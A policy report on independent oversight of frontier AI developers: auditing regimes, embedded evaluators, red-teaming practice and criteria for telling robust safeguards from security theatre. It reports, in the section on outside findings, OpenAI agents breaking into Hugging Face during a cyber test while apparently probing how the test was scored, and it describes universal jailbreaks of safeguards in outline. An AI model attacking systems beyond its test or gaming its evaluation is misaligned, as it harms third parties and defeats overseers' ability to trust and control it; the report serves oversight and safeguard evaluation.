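The European Commission comes closest to having all four powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its authority covers only models offered in the EU, so a developer could obey an order by withdrawing a model there and still sell it elsewhere.

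In the United States, the bodies that see models early have no authority over their release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Other parts of the government do have authority, as the June export-control order on Fable 5 showed. Prosecutors can also take a company to court, but a court can usually penalise it only after the harm, and only if somebody outside has learned of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

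According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Because developers commission the audits, auditors will be competing for their business. A developer that writes the rules it is audited against can also make the audit easier to pass by relaxing them.

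Supporters of the Illinois law include AVERI, an institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to information companies don't publish. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind staff, Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. With this protection, an evaluator could reuse its questions without worrying that the developer had trained a model on them.

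Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Neither had become law by the end of 2025. The legal protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient body.

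The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest American scheme and the weakest on paper. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- technical controls and monitoring during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
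- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

A board committee could be the most useful layer of oversight, because directors can stop a release without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But directors owe their positions to the company, and outsiders seldom learn what they decide or why.

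The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms in part as "police yourselves". Discussing Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Techzine had similarly warned in the summer that a company that writes the industry's rules may lock in its own advantage.

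### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An evaluator who only tests a finished product can find a weakness but may not learn that staff had already warned about it.

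Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not settled. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

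In October Anthropic gave employee-level access to six METR researchers. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant, Jacob Krell, who welcomed the step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Employee-level access gives evaluators as much to read as an employee has, and Krell expects six of them to spend most of their time keeping up.

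OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, speaking to staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
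| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments cover how models behave during training and inside the company, not how well OpenAI's safeguards stop outsiders from misusing a model. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners.

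The assessors also have much less access than an OpenAI employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

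Apollo's terms for publishing are better than its terms for interviewing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This is weaker than a right to publish, but readers would at least know that something was missing and roughly where.

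Interviews are useful only if employees feel safe talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the remaining staff now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor, and one of the three wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

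METR's work at Anthropic shows how much deep access can achieve without a right to publish. In a report separate from the embedded programme, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, which no outsider could have discovered from published material.

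But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic made them because the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Keeping training methods from rivals is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protected the public or only Anthropic's business.

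For an earlier METR exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement partly compensates for the redactions without revealing secrets, and its absence would give readers reason for concern.

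### What outside findings changed

Developers have usually acted on outside findings when they could fix the problem without delaying a release. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new vulnerabilities. An attacker could have used them to take over the systems the agent was using and to impersonate the user on other websites. The attack CAISI demonstrated worked about half the time. OpenAI cites the case as an example of rapid feedback that led to repairs.

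Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But the institute could not verify the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The institute's finding probably improved the safeguards, but it did not give the institute a say in whether they were good enough.

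The public learned of CAISI's view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" only through an announcement by Anthropic, the model's developer. The statement may well be accurate, since CAISI could have contradicted it and FAR.AI's tests in July also went well for Fable 5. But Anthropic did not say how many hours the testing took, which tests were run or what counted as success, so readers could not tell how strong an attacker the safeguards had withstood. Anthropic also had a reason to pass on praise and leave out reservations, because it was trying to restore confidence in a model that the government had just allowed back.

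In the same announcement, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for their tests. This would improve what the testers can see, but it would not let them publish more or stop a release.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports have had less visible effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, and it missed the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's August report understated this speedup. Anthropic has been more willing to change wording. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw an unredacted copy and then a revised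 version, and it expected Anthropic to change the public text to match.

METR also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity test. Two of its staff worked with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Their August report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. In several tests that year, environments that developers had believed were isolated turned out to be connected to real systems.

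OpenAI gave the investigators only six days on site, two at first and the rest over two later visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The inquiry is therefore weak evidence that nothing else went wrong, though these limits do not undermine the basic account of a coordinated attack.

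OpenAI had already paused some training when the report appeared, so the report cannot have caused that decision. It did give the public an account from people outside OpenAI, shortly before the pledges to embed evaluators. A developer or an evaluator chose to publish each of these cases. Private warnings may have changed other decisions, as OpenAI says they have, or developers may have ignored them.

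### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factory audits provide better evidence on whether it matters who hires and pays an auditor. In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke and sent a report to the state regulator. The scheme's formal safeguards barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

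Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system, and the rest kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

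- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

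A 20% chance of a repeat visit deters more cheating than it may seem to. An auditor who falsifies ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of being checked, has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one checked.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new system reduced that rate by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. A research summary by Duflo and colleagues reports that auditors under the old system found only 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when 59% actually were. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

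About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system, mainly because they discharged less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The proportion of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

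Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. 3ie, which supported the study, reported that the regulator was responding by changing its rules to make audits independent.

### From factories to AI models

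Under the Illinois law and the White House accord, as in Gujarat's old system, the company being audited hires the auditor. AI auditors may be more honest than Gujarat's were, and more people will read their reports. But the experiment shows that rules about qualifications and rotation are not enough when auditors depend on their clients for work. Illinois could require developers to pay into a central fund and let a public body assign the auditors, as the researchers did.

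Assigning auditors at random would be harder with AI developers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of organisations can test the strongest AI models, and some of those organisations do other business with the developers. An auditor assigned to one of six companies might also spend years there and come to depend on it. Paying auditors from a central fund would still remove the client's control over the fee, even if there were too few auditors to assign them largely at random.

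Repeat checks should carry over better to AI safeguards. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests, without the developer or the first team knowing in advance which ones. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and its safeguards, since a classifier may change within weeks. Surprise also matters, because a developer that knew when a test was coming could tighten its classifiers while it ran. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their ordinary audits and could similarly run their pollution controls harder on those days.

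The largest difference is in how repeatable the measurements are. Two engineers who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get similar results, but two teams that attack the same safeguard may not, because one may be more skilled or luckier and agreed standards for such tests are still at an early stage. A repeat check could easily catch an auditor that had not run the tests it reported, but would be less likely to catch one that had not tried hard enough.

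The results on emissions also depended on penalties. Honest audits gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. An AI auditor under the White House accord has no such regulator to report to. Customers, insurers or investors might react to a bad audit, but only if they can read it.

### Whether weak oversight is worse than none

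Some critics think a weak oversight body can do more harm than none, because people who hear that independent experts have examined a model assume that someone could have stopped a dangerous release. If they knew that nobody had that power, they would be more cautious and might demand a law. Mother Jones similarly criticizes OpenAI and its assessors for calling their work "collaborations" when OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate.

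The history of Anthropic's rules supports the critics. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, according to a NineTwoThree blog post. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this exception is that a careful developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one overtake it. But people who had relied on the promise could do nothing when Anthropic withdrew it.

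An evaluator who judges a company by the company's own policy has the same difficulty. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis of where it stands. If METR disagrees with that analysis, it can say so publicly, but Anthropic decides whether the threshold applies and could rewrite it.

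The reply to the critics is that weak bodies acquire the skill and access that stronger ones will need. Early in 2026 METR tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR (2026) describes the exercise as valuable partly for developing good practice for embedding evaluators. By October it had six researchers inside the company. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can order a developer to give it access to its systems, but it still needs people who know what to look for. Illinois's auditors will need the same knowledge in 2028, which they could not acquire from public documents.

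This reply is convincing for METR and the UK institute, which have built up expertise, but less so as a prediction that access will keep growing, because developers can narrow it again. OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and offered much less in November, although it says the November offer is a first phase.

The risk of false credibility depends a good deal on what the evaluators disclose. If they list the access they were refused, the tests they could not run, and the findings the developer removed, readers can discount the result accordingly. OpenAI itself disclosed one such limit when it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. If an oversight body accepts similar limits and publishes only a favourable conclusion, the developer gets credit for scrutiny it did not undergo.

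## Tests that separate robust safeguards from security theatre

A favourable assessment of a safeguard means little unless readers know what result would have been unfavourable. Most assessments of AI models rely on red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether this practice had become security theatre.

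### Red-teaming in 2024

They reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises with public accounts, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Practice differed along five axes:

- Purpose. One exercise looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.
- Threat model. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only send prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the training data.
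- Object of the test. Most testers used the model through an ordinary interface, but some experts received versions without guardrails.
- Setting. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, whereas two companies kept testing for six or seven months before release.
- Decisions. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

The setting affected what testers found. Some testers were short of time and kept returning to whichever subject produced harmful answers most easily, so harder subjects may have gone untested. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and nobody published the full cost.

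Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". They still found red-teaming useful, because in every case it exposed behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They had access only to public accounts, and companies may have done more in private. They attributed the lack of withheld models to conflicts of interest among companies' own testers and to outside testers' limited power, since outsiders can recommend withholding a model but usually cannot enforce it.

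### Reporting since then

Feffer and colleagues wanted every report to cover at least the resources used, success against goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. Developers and testers have improved most on reporting resources. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI have all published how many hours or how much money their tests took. FAR.AI also published the error rates of its automated graders, so readers can judge how far to trust its counts.

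Test results may also affect releases more than they used to. According to Goldman, Anthropic initially considered Mythos-class models too dangerous for the public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that an unnamed leading laboratory recently delayed a launch until it had stronger biological and cyber safeguards. This may be the same case.

But longer reports are not always clearer. Fable 5's system card ran to 319 pages but covered the hidden restriction on AI research in a single paragraph. Outsiders have started to check such documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with OpenAI's and Google's, to see how far readers could verify the claims. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries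 such as aviation and nuclear power.

The testing itself has changed less. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, presents a standard way of describing threat models but acknowledges that many questions about how to run such tests remain open. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most red teaming still focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, got a D−.

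### Seven tests

The seven tests in this table apply to technical safeguards and, with some adjustment, to organisational ones.

| Test | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | The owner says which attackers the safeguard should stop, and which it should not be expected to stop | The owner says only that the system is safe |
| Survival if the design is published | Testers who have the design need nearly as long as those who do not | Testers with the design succeed much faster |
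| Independent adaptive attackers | Outsiders who tailor their attacks to the safeguard fail, or need great effort | Only the owner has tested it, or only with old attacks |
| Measured cost to break | A figure in hours or money, with the method behind it | "Extensive testing", with no figures |
| Detection and repair | Records of how quickly the owner noticed and fixed past failures | Reports that nobody answers |
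| No easy substitute | Attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere for less | Another model or a public tool gives the same help |
| Withdrawal result fixed in advance | A published result that would make the owner suspend the system | The owner decides after seeing the result |

A threat model comes first because without one, no test result counts as a failure. If an expert breaks a filter, its owner can always reply that it was only meant to stop amateurs, which is fair if the owner said so beforehand.

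A safeguard's owner can test whether it would still work if its design were public, without publishing the design. The owner shows the design in confidence to one group of testers, withholds it from another group of similar skill, and compares how long each group takes to break the safeguard. If the uninformed group needs 40 hours and the informed group needs 35, secrecy adds little protection. If the informed group needs only two hours, the safeguard depends on secrecy.

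Independent testing corrects for the owners' incentive to stop looking for flaws once their own tests go well. Adaptive testing corrects for the flattering results that filters get on fixed lists of attacks, which, as Schulhoff points out in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, were written to break other models. Schulhoff ran a large prompt-hacking competition and sells courses on AI security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but Nasr and colleagues' results support him on this point.

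The resources needed to break a safeguard are meaningful only when compared with those its threat model assumes an attacker has. The owner should also report what the attack achieved and whether others could simply copy it.

Skilled attackers eventually break most safeguards, so owners also have to notice failures and repair them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A reporting address is close to pure theatre if nobody acts on the reports, because it reassures the public without getting failures fixed.

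Owners have little control over whether attackers have an easy substitute, since that depends on other companies' models. A safeguard may fail this test without being flawed, but an easy substitute still limits how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

The owner should decide before testing which result would lead to withdrawing the model, because it will have more to lose afterwards, when customers depend on the model and competitors are waiting. The rule also has to be one the owner can keep. If any jailbreak led to withdrawal, hardly any model would stay available, and developers would soon drop the rule. A more workable rule might be to suspend answers on advanced biology if outsiders find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours and the developer cannot repair it within a week.

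### What existing standards cover

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards it will use, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. In the first step, the developer turns a policy such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind. The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or review it. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* does not cover model theft, and it accepts that developers may keep commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved.

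The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations mostly describes its member companies' practices rather than setting requirements. It notes that a company's own testers may have blind spots, and that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, sometimes including the weights. This access brings a test closer to conditions after a leak. The report also describes attempts to model residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

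Timm and colleagues define FAR.AI's Minimal Standard by a set of attacks. A model fails if any known or easily found attack from this set can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI chose the set so that developers could meet the standard with publicly described defences that several competitors already use. Failing is therefore good evidence that a model's safeguards are inadequate, but passing is only weak evidence that they are robust. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July test, yet in early August Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got it to help with cyberattacks.

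FAR.AI's random attacks are still useful for finding weak points. Timm and colleagues compared them with expert-built attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in five subjects per model, and the two sets of success rates rose and fell together (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Experts mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively, so a developer can find many of them with cheap automated tests before paying experts.

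A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The author sets out the main claims, the evidence for each and the assumptions they depend on, as engineers do in some other high-risk industries. A developer might claim, for example, that nobody could get detailed help with a nerve agent in less than 100 hours, assuming its testers were at least as skilled as the likely attackers. Critics can then challenge that assumption directly. The AI Security Institute published an example for misuse safeguards alongside *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic published a similar document for Claude 4, explaining why it considered the remaining risk low and what it had to keep doing for the safeguards to stay effective.

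| Test | AISI principles | Frontier Model Forum report | FAR.AI Minimal Standard | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes | Yes | Partly: common attacks only | Yes |
| Survival if published | No | Partly, through testers' access | Partly: relies on publicly described defences | Only if the author lists secrecy as an assumption |
| Independent adaptive attackers | Independent, but not necessarily adaptive | Describes both, requires neither | Independent, not adaptive | Optional |
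| Cost to break | Optional | Partly, in risk models | Yes, on the leaderboard | Optional |
| Detection and repair | Yes, through reassessment | Yes | No, only new tests | Often, as a condition of use |
| No easy substitute | No | No | Partly, by comparing models | Optional |
| Fixed withdrawal result | No | No | No | Optional |

"Optional" appears often in the last column because a safety case is a way of setting out an argument, and its author chooses what to argue. A developer could write a tidy safety case without mentioning other models or saying when it would withdraw its own. The institute sees value in sharing the final justification with outside reviewers, who could ask about such omissions.

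None of the four requires a withdrawal result. The institute's last step comes closest, but if a developer decides whether its evidence is sufficient only after seeing it, the developer can choose a standard that the model already meets.

A newer paper, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, may fill some of the gaps. It finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work and proposes standard measures of how easily attackers can get past them. It also recommends that developers report on each major version they offer, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers. Finally, it sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine the results and show which kinds of attacker a set of safeguards can stop, much as RAND's levels do for the security of weights.

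### Five cases

The verdicts in this table are this reference's own judgement of the public evidence.

| Test | Fable 5's classifiers | Mythos Preview invitation list | Fable 5's hidden degradation | Refusal training on open weights | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partly: detailed lists of blocked uses came only after the suspension | Partly: clear purpose, less clear attackers | Pass: developers of rival models | Varies by developer | Fail: left to each company |
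| Survival if published | Probable pass: the general method is public | Partly: the list would survive, but the web address was guessable | Fail: Anthropic said a visible version had to be more robust | Fail: anyone with the weights can remove it | Pass: it has no hidden parts |
| Independent adaptive attackers | Partly: outsiders tested it, but mostly Anthropic reported the results | Fail: no known test before the breach | Fail: no known test | Fail: researchers remove it easily | Partly: an outside auditor, but the company chooses it |
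| Cost to break | Partly: high for known attacks, unknown for adaptive ones | Fail: no measurement, and a shared login was enough | Fail: no measurement | Fail: measured, and very low | Fail: no legal penalty |
| Detection and repair | Partly: repair within three weeks, but outsiders found the flaw | Partly: weeks to detect, 90 minutes to contain | Fail: users could not see mistakes to report them | Fail: nobody can recall the copies | Partly: a board committee must see that problems get fixed |
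| No easy substitute | Pass so far in biology, fail in chemistry | Pass in April, less clear since | Fail: rivals can use other models | Fail: other open models are available | Fail: binds only those who signed |
| Fixed withdrawal result | Fail: none known | Fail: none known | Fail: none known | Fail: withdrawal is impossible | Fail: none set |
| Overall | Robust against moderately skilled attackers, unproven against the best | A real control with poor checks | Mostly obscurity | Little protection against determined users | Close to theatre so far |

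Fable 5's classifiers have the best record of the five. Quartz reports that, according to Anthropic, the American government, the UK institute and other outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking the model and its safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The classifiers also measurably limit the cyber capability available to people who don't get past them. They pass flagged cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cyber tests. The unrestricted version of Fable 5 scores far higher.

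A withdrawal rule would have helped Anthropic as well as the public. It might have settled June's dispute over how serious Amazon's bypass was. If Anthropic had published a rule in the spring, officials could have objected to it before the launch instead of ordering restrictions three days after it.

The conclusion about the Mythos Preview list applies only to the customers Anthropic invited, but the intruders got in through a contractor. Following GovAI's advice to assess each version separately would have drawn attention to that route, because it had fewer safeguards than the others and arguably weaker checks on who was using it.

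Fable 5's hidden degradation failed nearly every test, but it was not theatre in Schneier's sense. Theatre is meant to reassure an audience, but most people affected by this measure would not have known it existed. The measure was weak because it depended on them not noticing it.

Refusal training on a model with public weights stops someone who downloads the model and simply asks for something dangerous. But the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough to undo this training. Refusal training becomes security theatre if the developer presents it as protection against people willing to do this. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would take more effort to undo, but the developer still could not withdraw the model after release.

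For the White House accord, the "attacker" is a company that wants to break its own promise, and the accord's strength depends on how much that company would lose by doing so. At present it might lose some reputation, if anyone found out. The accord could quickly become more robust if the companies agreed on a common audit standard and let auditors publish the results.

### Objections

A weak barrier still stops casual misuse, and casual users probably far outnumber skilled attackers. But the share of people a barrier stops can differ greatly from the share of risk it removes. The Frontier Model Forum describes residual-risk models that use estimates of the number, skill and persistence of attackers. This simplified example uses invented numbers for 1,000 people who might misuse a model.

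| Group | People | Chance that each does serious harm with the model's help | Expected serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Persistent | 90 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 |
| Skilled | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.20 |

A filter that stops only the casual group blocks 90% of the people but prevents 0.09 of the 0.38 expected harms, or about 24% of the risk. If skilled users' chance of doing harm were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 50, the same filter would remove about 39%. Either reduction could be worth having if the filter is cheap, so the objection is a good reason to keep weak barriers, but it does not justify releasing a more dangerous model because it has one. A developer that says its filter is for casual misuse will not mislead anyone about how much protection it gives.

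Visible measures might also deter people from trying, and to the extent that they do, they reduce risk and are not theatre. Schulhoff doubts that filters have this effect, because people in his live red-teaming challenges kept going even when a filter slowed them down. But contestants are a poor guide to criminals, because they came to break the system and nobody will arrest them for it. Criminals have more reason to fear being identified, so an identity check or a credible warning about monitoring should deter them more than a filter that only refuses requests. Some of them will go to another model instead. A developer that claims a deterrent effect should be able to show that attempts fell after it introduced the measure, and ideally that they did not rise elsewhere.

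Developers could train their models specifically against any fixed set of published attacks, and FAR.AI has tried to limit this risk. It publishes the standard and its general method but held some attacks back, and it gives the unredacted report only to governments, developers and established researchers who ask for it. The techniques it uses can also be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the random test sampled 1,000. A developer that trained its model to resist all those combinations would make it harder to attack, which is the purpose of the standard.

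Evaluators can check whether a model was trained too narrowly by comparing how it handles published attacks and similar unpublished ones. If it lets through 2 in 1,000 of the published attacks but 40 in 1,000 of the others, the developer has probably trained it to pass the test without fixing the underlying weakness. The other tests are harder to train for, because training a model doesn't make a company answer its email or keep a promise to withdraw the model. But a company can still make those tests easier by writing an undemanding threat model or by promising to withdraw the model only after a result that will never occur. Outsiders can spot this only if the company publishes the threat model and the withdrawal condition before testing starts.
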